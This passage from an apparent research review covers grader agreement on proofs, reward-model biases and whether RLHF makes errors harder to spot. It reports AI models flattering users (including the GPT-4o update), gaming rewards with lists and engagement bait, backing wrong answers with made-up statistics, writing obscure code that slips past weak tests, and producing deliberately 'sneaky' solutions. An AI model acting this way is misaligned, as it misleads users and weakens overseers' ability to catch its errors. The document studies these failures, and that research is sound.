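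The correlation between the two sets of grades was only 0.49. A marker who is always one point harsher wouldn't lower the correlation, so the markers must also have ranked the solutions differently, although some of this could reflect different standards between the two who shared the work. The constant gap would do little harm in training with GRPO, but the differences in ranking could do more. Gohr and colleagues cite an earlier study by Moore in which four mathematics professors graded six proofs. The professors' grades differed more because they disagreed about how serious a mistake was than because someone had misjudged the proof.

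Agreement was much higher in *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). Teaching assistants at a private American university graded 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question, choosing from a fixed list of descriptions of how good each part was. A graduate and an undergraduate assistant chose the same description 86.7% of the time. When they disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. But a shared rubric doesn't guarantee this much agreement. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), two reviewers with the same rubric gave identical scores to only about 45% of quiz answers.

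| What the experts graded | Possible grades | Pairs of grades | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition proofs | 2 | about 500 | 90.4% |
| Five-part proof question | fixed descriptions | 150 | 86.7% |
| Research mathematics | 4 | 144 | 56.2% |
| Handwritten college quizzes | several score levels | 171 | about 45% |
| First-year university proofs | 6 | 65 | 32.3% |

Across these studies, agreement between graders seems to depend more on the number of possible grades and on having a clear rule about which flaws to forgive than on the difficulty of the mathematics, which doesn't predict agreement. A pass-or-fail verdict avoids many arguments about how serious a flaw is, but it gives a nearly complete proof the same grade as a hopeless one if both fail.

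Severity is also what model graders and people disagree about most. Mahinpei and colleagues had o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, grade the same 30 answers. It chose the same description as the graduate assistants 67.3% of the time. On the last part of the question, the two human graders agreed on 93.3% of answers, while the model agreed with either of them on only 33.3%. It had often found a real mistake but penalized it more heavily than the human graders did. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different approach from the instructor's.

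Newer work has found the same sensitivity to a reference solution. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts reviewed 29 proofs that a model judge had marked wrong and agreed with the judge on 26. In the other three, the judge had compared the proof with a more extensive human one and marked it wrong for omitting a case that the problem never asked for. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that an automatic grader of olympiad proofs was occasionally too harsh on unconventional but correct solutions, but it also seemed to catch details that human graders overlook.

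A weak model can reject a correct proof. Gohr and colleagues tested this with a proof that infinitely many multiples of 6 are the sum of two primes. Every prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, so at least one of these groups must be infinite. Adding 5 to any prime in the first group, or 7 to any prime in the second, gives a multiple of 6. GPT-4.1 called the argument unjustified and suggested using the "infinitely many" primes that leave a remainder of 3, but 3 is the only such prime. The stronger o4-mini and GPT-5 accepted the proof.

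### Does help from a model make experts more accurate?

Human graders tend to overlook errors and models tend to report too many, so combining them seems natural. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of code. To test it, they had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, and had other contractors review the programs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than CriticGPT did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

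Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. The assisted reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than the unaided reviews. In blind comparisons, other contractors preferred the assisted reviews to the unaided ones 60% of the time.

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison suggests that raters miss many problems, but it doesn't show that critiques made them four times better at finding them, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had already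 flagged, and some critiques may have persuaded raters of problems that weren't real.

In the most direct test of accuracy, however, critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors. They had 20 minutes to decide, without running any code, which of two solutions to a hard programming problem passed the tests. The researchers had needed many attempts from the model to find solutions that people struggled to tell apart, and the critic, with one attempt at each critique, couldn't spot the bugs either. An assistant helps only if it can find errors the expert would miss, and 2024 models often couldn't do so on problems at the limit of their own ability.

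After the first several hundred proofs, the judges of the Open Proof Corpus also had help from o4-mini, which gave them a short summary of each proof and a list of up to four possible problems. It was prompted to report anything it was unsure about and not to give a verdict. Judges said the lists made them faster and better at finding errors, but Dekoninck and colleagues didn't measure either effect. To check for bias, they compared how often the judges' verdicts matched o4-mini's own before and after the judges got this help, and found no significant difference. This makes a large bias unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. Two judges who see the same list could also be more likely to miss the same flaw, if both concentrate on the listed problems.

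A later trial supports the decision to leave out the verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked whether sentences were factually correct, with different kinds of help from a model. They tended to rely on the model too much when they saw its overall verdict with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning. But they were also least likely to reject good advice when they saw the reasoning and verdicts together, and their accuracy then reached 86%, or 84% if they also saw the model's confidence.

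Expert grading still takes a lot of time. The 48 graders for *QEDBENCH*, who had PhD-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science, spent more than 1,000 hours on the work. OpenAI's contractors took 50 minutes to review a short program. At that rate, grading the 5.3 million outputs from the training run of R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experimental model, would take more than four million hours. But experts can grade enough outputs to train or test an automated judge. Dekoninck and colleagues trained one on 1,733 of their graded proofs.

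## What do models learn from human preferences besides being right?

A preference reward model learns whatever predicts the choices of the raters or users who supplied its comparisons. That includes correctness, but also list formatting, length, a confident tone and agreement with the user. Some of these preferences are weak in the human data, but they still matter because training favors high-scoring outputs, so a small but consistent bonus can shape nearly all of the trained model's outputs.

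### How a taste becomes a reward

Raters agree more on some questions than on others. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark errors in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with five people labelling each of 200 pairs of texts. Agreement, measured with Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected statistic like kappa, was 0.94 on whether the model had refused to answer. It was only 0.64 on whether the text contained a factual error, which takes more work to check.

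Those figures cover specific errors. For overall preference, we can calculate a minimum rate of agreement between raters from how well a model predicts their choices. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that a large preference reward model predicted about 72% of held-out choices in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. No model can reliably predict choices on which raters are evenly split, so 72% accuracy implies that two raters who judge the same pair independently agree at least about 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²). Actual agreement could be much higher, since the model's own mistakes also lower its accuracy.

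Random disagreement tends to average out over many comparisons, but a taste that many raters share does not. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. If the answers were otherwise equally good, the Bradley-Terry model would fit this choice rate with a reward gap of

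ln(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64

so every list would get a bonus of 0.64, whatever it contained.

Suppose the policy writes 16 equally good answers to a question, four of them as lists. Under GRPO, each list has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The size of the bonus for lists doesn't affect these numbers, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, and here only the bonus creates any spread. Annotators chose answers with jargon over answers without it only 54.4% of the time, which translates into a bonus of 0.18, but if four of the 16 answers used jargon, the advantages would be the same. Real answers also differ in quality, which dilutes a small bonus. When they are about equally good, though, training can push the policy towards writing lists every time, even though raters chose the answer without a list in a third of cases.

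Reward models can also favor features that people don't. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, then compared reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs per feature. People also liked lists, and the reward models' choices differed from the majority vote on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they differed on more than half. Across five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

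### Length

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so raters' choices can teach a reward model to favour length itself. Developers now curate their data to prevent this, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. Each question had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a right answer (171 words) and a padded version of the right answer (477 words).

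An older reward model did no better than chance at picking the right answer when the right and wrong answers were similar in length, but it usually picked the right one when it was padded. Padding the right answer had the opposite effect on several newer models, making them more likely to score the wrong answer higher.

Penalising length directly can cause a different problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and a preference reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every token (a word or part of a word) in the output. The table compares the average results of four runs with no penalty and four with the strongest penalty.

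| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty made the policy briefer, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, though, so a developer who checked only that and length would have thought the fix had worked. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty replaced a bias towards length with one towards confidence, since dropping hedges saves words and reward models also favour confidence. Runs without the penalty kept the original model's confidence and accuracy, so the penalty did cause the change. But it could have lowered accuracy in another way, such as by leaving the model less room to work out an answer.

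Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a fix that removes a reward model's bias from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward model can help one starting policy and harm another, because the policies give it different outputs to score. To tell whether a fix worked, a developer has to optimise a policy against the corrected reward and then measure several biases in the policy's outputs. None of the 30 published mitigation studies they surveyed reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved.

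### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of tone by having models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers.

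Separate raters scored the answers' overall quality, and these scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high scores, since better answers may sound more assertive. But in an earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered quality scores much less than refusals did. Training a reward model on scores like these would push it to penalise refusals more heavily than factual errors.

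Current reward models still penalise expressions of doubt. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to short answers. All five models they tested favoured a blunt wrong answer over a hedged one, whereas an ideal reward model would do the opposite because the hedge warns the reader. Hedging the right answer also reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

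This bias was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's internal activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. The models then scored direct wording higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where they had ranked them incorrectly. The models therefore had some information about their own uncertainty, which their general preference for confident wording had hidden.

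### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a false belief. Sharma and colleagues argued early on that human feedback encourages it. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, but even the strongest features changed an answer's chance of being chosen by only about six percentage points. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

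They then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a truthful one 95% of the time, but the truthful answers were bare corrections, while the sycophantic ones were persuasive arguments selected from 4,096 attempts using another reward model. When the truthful answers also explained why the user was wrong, they usually scored higher, although the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

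Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against this reward model, but the language model was already sycophantic beforehand, so earlier training must have contributed. When Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased.

A newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to grade how strongly answers endorsed users' claims and whether those claims were valid. The grader matched human labels on about 92% of test items. The table shows how often the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus how often the less agreeable one was.

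| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak. Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The comparable figure for lists was 65.5% in the data Bharadwaj and colleagues studied. Much of the preference for agreement is also harmless, because agreeing with a valid claim is correct.

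The 23.4% figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is the worrying one. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own messages. For HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests, and for Community Alignment, annotators were recruited in five countries to capture diverse values. People may be more forgiving of flattery when it is directed at them, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, so this comparison can't establish that.

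Replacing people with a model judge doesn't remove the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the more sycophantic answer about half the time, while general-purpose models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. The method that Fein and colleagues used to reduce the bias against hedging didn't work well on sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave a rare public account of this kind of failure after an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

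According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings, so user feedback is a likely contributor but not a proven sole cause.

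The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward, because a test of whether users are pleased will favour a model that has learned to please them. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, and results including thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the user results. It has since said it will add such tests and block releases over behaviour problems even when user metrics look good.

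### When the score rises and quality falls

Too much training against an imperfect reward model can undo the gains from earlier training. To measure this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

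They measured distance from the starting model with d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how much a policy's distribution of outputs has changed. One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n outputs and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The gain in gold score then follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it follows

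R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes the initial benefit of optimising, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. In the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and would fall to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

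A fall in true quality under harder optimisation suggests that the reward model is systematically wrong about some outputs, for example because it favours length or confidence, and that the policy is learning to produce those outputs. Ordinary random noise can't explain the fall. If the learned reward were true quality plus well-behaved independent noise, harder optimisation would still raise true quality, though by less than the score indicated.

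Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. A common safeguard, subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model, only had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The decline also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in these methods and may have made it worse.

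The 2022 study had no clear formula for the value of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two terms limits the gain. With few comparisons, moving further from the starting model adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. More comparisons raise the limit, but slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

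Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The formula closely fitted the best achievable gains, although a plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. The pattern also held when they added realistic random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, which supports the idea that random disagreement is a smaller problem than a shared taste. But both this study and the one by Gao and colleagues defined quality by the gold model's preferences, so any bias that the gold model had picked up from people would have counted as an improvement.

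### What preference rewards can do

Despite these problems, developers use preference rewards because many requests, such as those for an essay outline or a meal plan, have no answer key. Training on mathematics doesn't prepare models well for these requests. Bhaskar and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 19.9 on four chat and writing benchmarks. The same base model averaged 46.8 after they used a preference reward to train it to reason.

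They first trained the model to write a reasoning trace, using 6,000 examples from Google's Gemini, then ran reinforcement learning on about 7,500 real user requests. The trace was rewarded only if it led to a response that the reward model scored highly. For every model that reasoned first, they trained a matching one that answered directly. These results are for their best model, which started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

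| | WildBench (chat) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | ArenaHard V2 (chat) | MMLU-Redux (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With trace, before reinforcement learning | 14.3 | 34.5 | 9.5 | 70.6 |
| Preference reward, no trace | 42.0 | 45.6 | 19.9 | 71.7 |
| Preference reward, with trace | 50.4 | 58.7 | 22.9 | 70.0 |

Most of the improvement in chat came from the preference reward, and reasoning before answering added another 8 points on average. Language models scored the chat benchmarks, and they may share some of the reward model's preferences. However, human evaluators on WildBench also favoured a version that reasoned before answering over its counterpart that answered directly.

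The choice of reward model made a large difference. In tests starting from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker reward model cut the reasoning policy's average chat score from 35.4 to 14.8. A stronger one raised it to 39.0, but the knowledge score fell from 61.7 to 47.7. Bhaskar and colleagues write that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat, which fits their other benchmarks but not the drop in the knowledge score.

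The gains also don't show that the reasoning became more valid. Training preserved or improved accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems, but the models that reasoned first did not substantially outperform those that answered directly. Both kinds of model also learned to exploit the reward. Those that answered directly overused surface features such as bullet lists, while those that reasoned first used subtler tricks such as engagement bait.

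## Does training for human approval make errors harder to spot?

A policy can get more approval by making fewer errors, or by making errors that raters don't notice. In the best-known test of whether RLHF makes errors harder to notice, people accepted far more wrong answers after training than before. However, flaws in how the researchers trained the models make this weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. A newer study that used models as raters found a milder effect, in which preference training made raters more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Rewarding a policy only for correct answers can also make its solutions hard to check, and the first method for preventing this reduced the policy's accuracy.

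### More approval without more accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge models' outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then arguing for its choice. Another wrote Python programs for difficult problems with an average of 34 tests each.

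The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers to the passage questions. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgments, and none knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

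Two of the three training set-ups used the passage questions, each with a different preference reward model. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the general one on Chatbot Arena votes. The third set-up rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions per task.

| Set-up | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
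|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The false-positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase.

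About half of the answers to the passage questions were right, so J is about 1 minus twice the evaluators' error rate. It fell from roughly 0.18 to 0.04 with the general reward and from 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific one. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators would have been more accurate if they had reversed all their verdicts.

Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two passage set-ups and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible evaluators can't account for the increase. The evaluators didn't try less hard after the model was trained, either. The readers still used their full three minutes, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

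### What the trained models did differently

Before training, the arguments for wrong answers were often easy to fault. Some defended one option and then switched to the other, and some cited evidence that was irrelevant or made no sense. After training, the arguments stuck to one option, and their invented or selectively quoted evidence looked relevant. In one example, about the effects of open-access publishing, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator gave as a reason for agreeing.

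The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Evaluators therefore relied more on their own three to five tests, and some wrong programs passed them all. In one case, the evaluator found the error in the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

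Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations. Their probe did little better than guessing, although a similar one had identified deliberately sabotaged code almost perfectly in earlier work.

### How much of this came from human feedback?

Wen and colleagues lacked enough human evaluations to train a model of human judgment for the programming task, so they based the reward on how their evaluators worked. They observed that the evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, meaning those that the starting model's programs passed most often.

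This two-test check was a reasonable substitute for the evaluators. Its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and 0.49 between the full set of tests and the evaluators. But a check that runs two easy tests is also a weak verifier, and a developer who used one in RLVR could get the same result without any human raters. The programming result is therefore partly about weak verifiers, since people who check programs with easy tests will wrongly accept programs from a policy that has learned to pass such tests.

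As a control, the researchers rewarded models only for correct answers to the passage questions and for programs that passed every test. Evaluators judged 160 of the original questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less than in the original experiment. The passage model wasn't rewarded for better arguments, and evaluators often responded that they were unsure. They became more confident and better calibrated on programs. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the original effect.

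The passage results have a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the policy received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage during training. According to GPT-4o, the missing text contained information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the passage. The policy therefore usually had to guess, and the reward could reflect only how plausible its argument sounded.

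When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward, the policy learned to choose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% after they gave the full passages to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. They also found that the programming set-up had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

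Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real evaluation has the same limits. That is a fair reason to limit what the reward model sees, since a hurried rater can't check a long passage either. It is a less convincing reason to hide most of the passage from the policy, and the original paper mentioned neither choice.

The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators. When they tested the newer model with the passages still cut short, its accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling, and they counted this as an absence of reward hacking. But a model that is guessing could still learn to argue more convincingly, and testing for that would require human readers.

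The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but mostly when the policy could raise its reward only by being more persuasive. That could happen in practice on problems too hard for both the policy and its raters, but it is less likely when the policy can also raise its reward by being right. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had three or ten minutes, much less time than experts take to grade long outputs.

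In two other studies, training made models produce more misleading text, which supports the general concern, but these results don't measure whether people became worse at noticing it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing another model's beliefs. In one test with a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

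### Measuring whether explanations expose errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing*, developed a measure of how well a model's explanations help a rater judge its answers. A rater first judges each answer without the explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly. A rater then judges the answers with the explanation, and the measure, called balanced verifiability, is the average accuracy across the groups:

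v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Here v₁ is the rater's accuracy on right answers that were initially accepted, and v₂ is the accuracy on right answers initially rejected. For wrong answers, v₃ is the accuracy on those initially rejected, and v₄ on those initially accepted. The last group is the most revealing because it contains errors that a rater missed and a good explanation should expose. Each group counts equally, however few answers it contains. A rater who accepts everything scores 1 on both groups of right answers and 0 on both groups of wrong ones, for an overall score of 0.5, the same as guessing.

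In one study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition-style mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. Each figure comes from 152 judgments, so the gap is only four judgments and could easily be due to chance. The students had passed a placement test and could probably solve many of the problems themselves, which left little for an explanation to add.

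All the other evaluations used three small commercial models instead of people. When explanations were provided, the models' verdicts agreed with the students' at a kappa of about 0.50, compared with roughly 0.80 between the expert judges of competition proofs. The training results therefore show what makes errors harder for small models to catch, and only suggest what would happen with people.

Zhu and colleagues tested two families of open models at successive stages of training. The relevant stages are supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which then trains it directly on preference comparisons. These are the results for Tulu3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics.

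| | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's accuracy | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| Rater's accuracy on right answers first accepted | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Rater's accuracy on right answers first rejected | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| Rater's accuracy on wrong answers first rejected | 0.872 | 0.824 |
| Rater's accuracy on wrong answers first accepted | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| Balanced verifiability | 0.854 | 0.823 |

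The largest change was in the errors that raters had missed without an explanation. With the explanation, they caught 71.7% of these errors before DPO and 60.2% after. Further training raised the rate to 65.6%.

That drop was the largest of its kind, but its direction was typical. Across two model families and four benchmarks, raters became less accurate after DPO on 14 of 16 groups of wrong answers and more accurate on 14 of 16 groups of right ones. On average, the share of wrong answers they caught fell by 3.9 percentage points, and the share of right answers they accepted rose by 6.5 points. Balanced verifiability rose in six of the eight comparisons.

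Raters mostly became more willing to accept answers, without getting worse overall at telling right from wrong. That is still a problem for anyone who relies on raters to catch errors. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers, which removes cues to errors. This is consistent with the way many reward models give higher scores to confident, polished text.

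But the wrong answers also changed. A policy that improves from 66% to 82% accuracy has probably stopped making its easiest mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to spot no matter how it explains them. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare explanations for the same wrong answers before and after training.

The same problem affects comparisons with stronger models. On grade-school mathematics, raters caught 59.5% of the previously missed errors from Llama3.1-8B but only 7.3% of those from DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 answered 95.9% of questions correctly, so its few errors came from unusual questions, and some may have been mistakes in the answer key. Greater accuracy also did not always make errors harder to catch. On competition mathematics, Llama 4 Maverick answered 90.3% of questions correctly and had the highest balanced verifiability of the seven models.

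Rewriting the explanations helped raters only when it added information. Simplifying them made raters less accurate on grade-school mathematics, by up to 0.08 on the balanced measure. Adding doubt only to the answers the model was least confident in worked no better than adding it to all of them. The method that worked for mathematics pointed out where each solution disagreed with the model's other attempts, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, raters needed notes from a stronger model that had checked each claim.

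### Training for solutions that a weaker model can check

Another approach is to make checkability part of the reward. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using grade-school mathematics and models from the GPT-4 family. They call a solution legible if a reader can easily check it and notice any error.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging the starting model's, and they took longer. An accurate reward for answers therefore doesn't guarantee readable steps, although the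 similar control in the study by Wen and colleagues did much less harm than the flawed rewards.

To keep the solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large "prover" and a much smaller "verifier". The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then has to convince the verifier, either with a correct solution (the "helpful" role) or with an incorrect one (the "sneaky" role). The verifier's next round of training includes the sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked once is less likely to work again.

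Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts in the same role. The prover's reward is

- V′ if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role
- −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1 if V′ is zero or negative

A helpful prover earns 0.5 for a correct solution that scores 0.5 above average and −0.5 for an equally convincing wrong one. Even for a correct solution, it earns −1 if the score is below average.

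An example from OpenAI shows how the sneaky solutions changed between rounds. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover set up the problem correctly but wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss this mistake.

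Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and more of them were correct. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable with a much smaller verifier, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

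A variant without roles was closer to ordinary RLHF because it rewarded the prover only with the verifier's score. In each round, the researchers kept training the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were right. Retraining the verifier on these outputs usually delayed the drop in accuracy in later rounds, but people became no better at judging the solutions. The test with people was a flawed pilot, so it doesn't rule out a benefit. Still, the method with the best evidence of helping people used an answer key as well as a measure of persuasiveness.

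### The cost of legibility

Training with the game raised accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". They suspected that it came partly from using the same text as both the model's working and its explanation to a reader, and proposed using a separate model for each.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver only to get right answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, but when that answer was wrong, the translator lost reward for making the answer more convincing than average.

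| Model | Accuracy on grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only on right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
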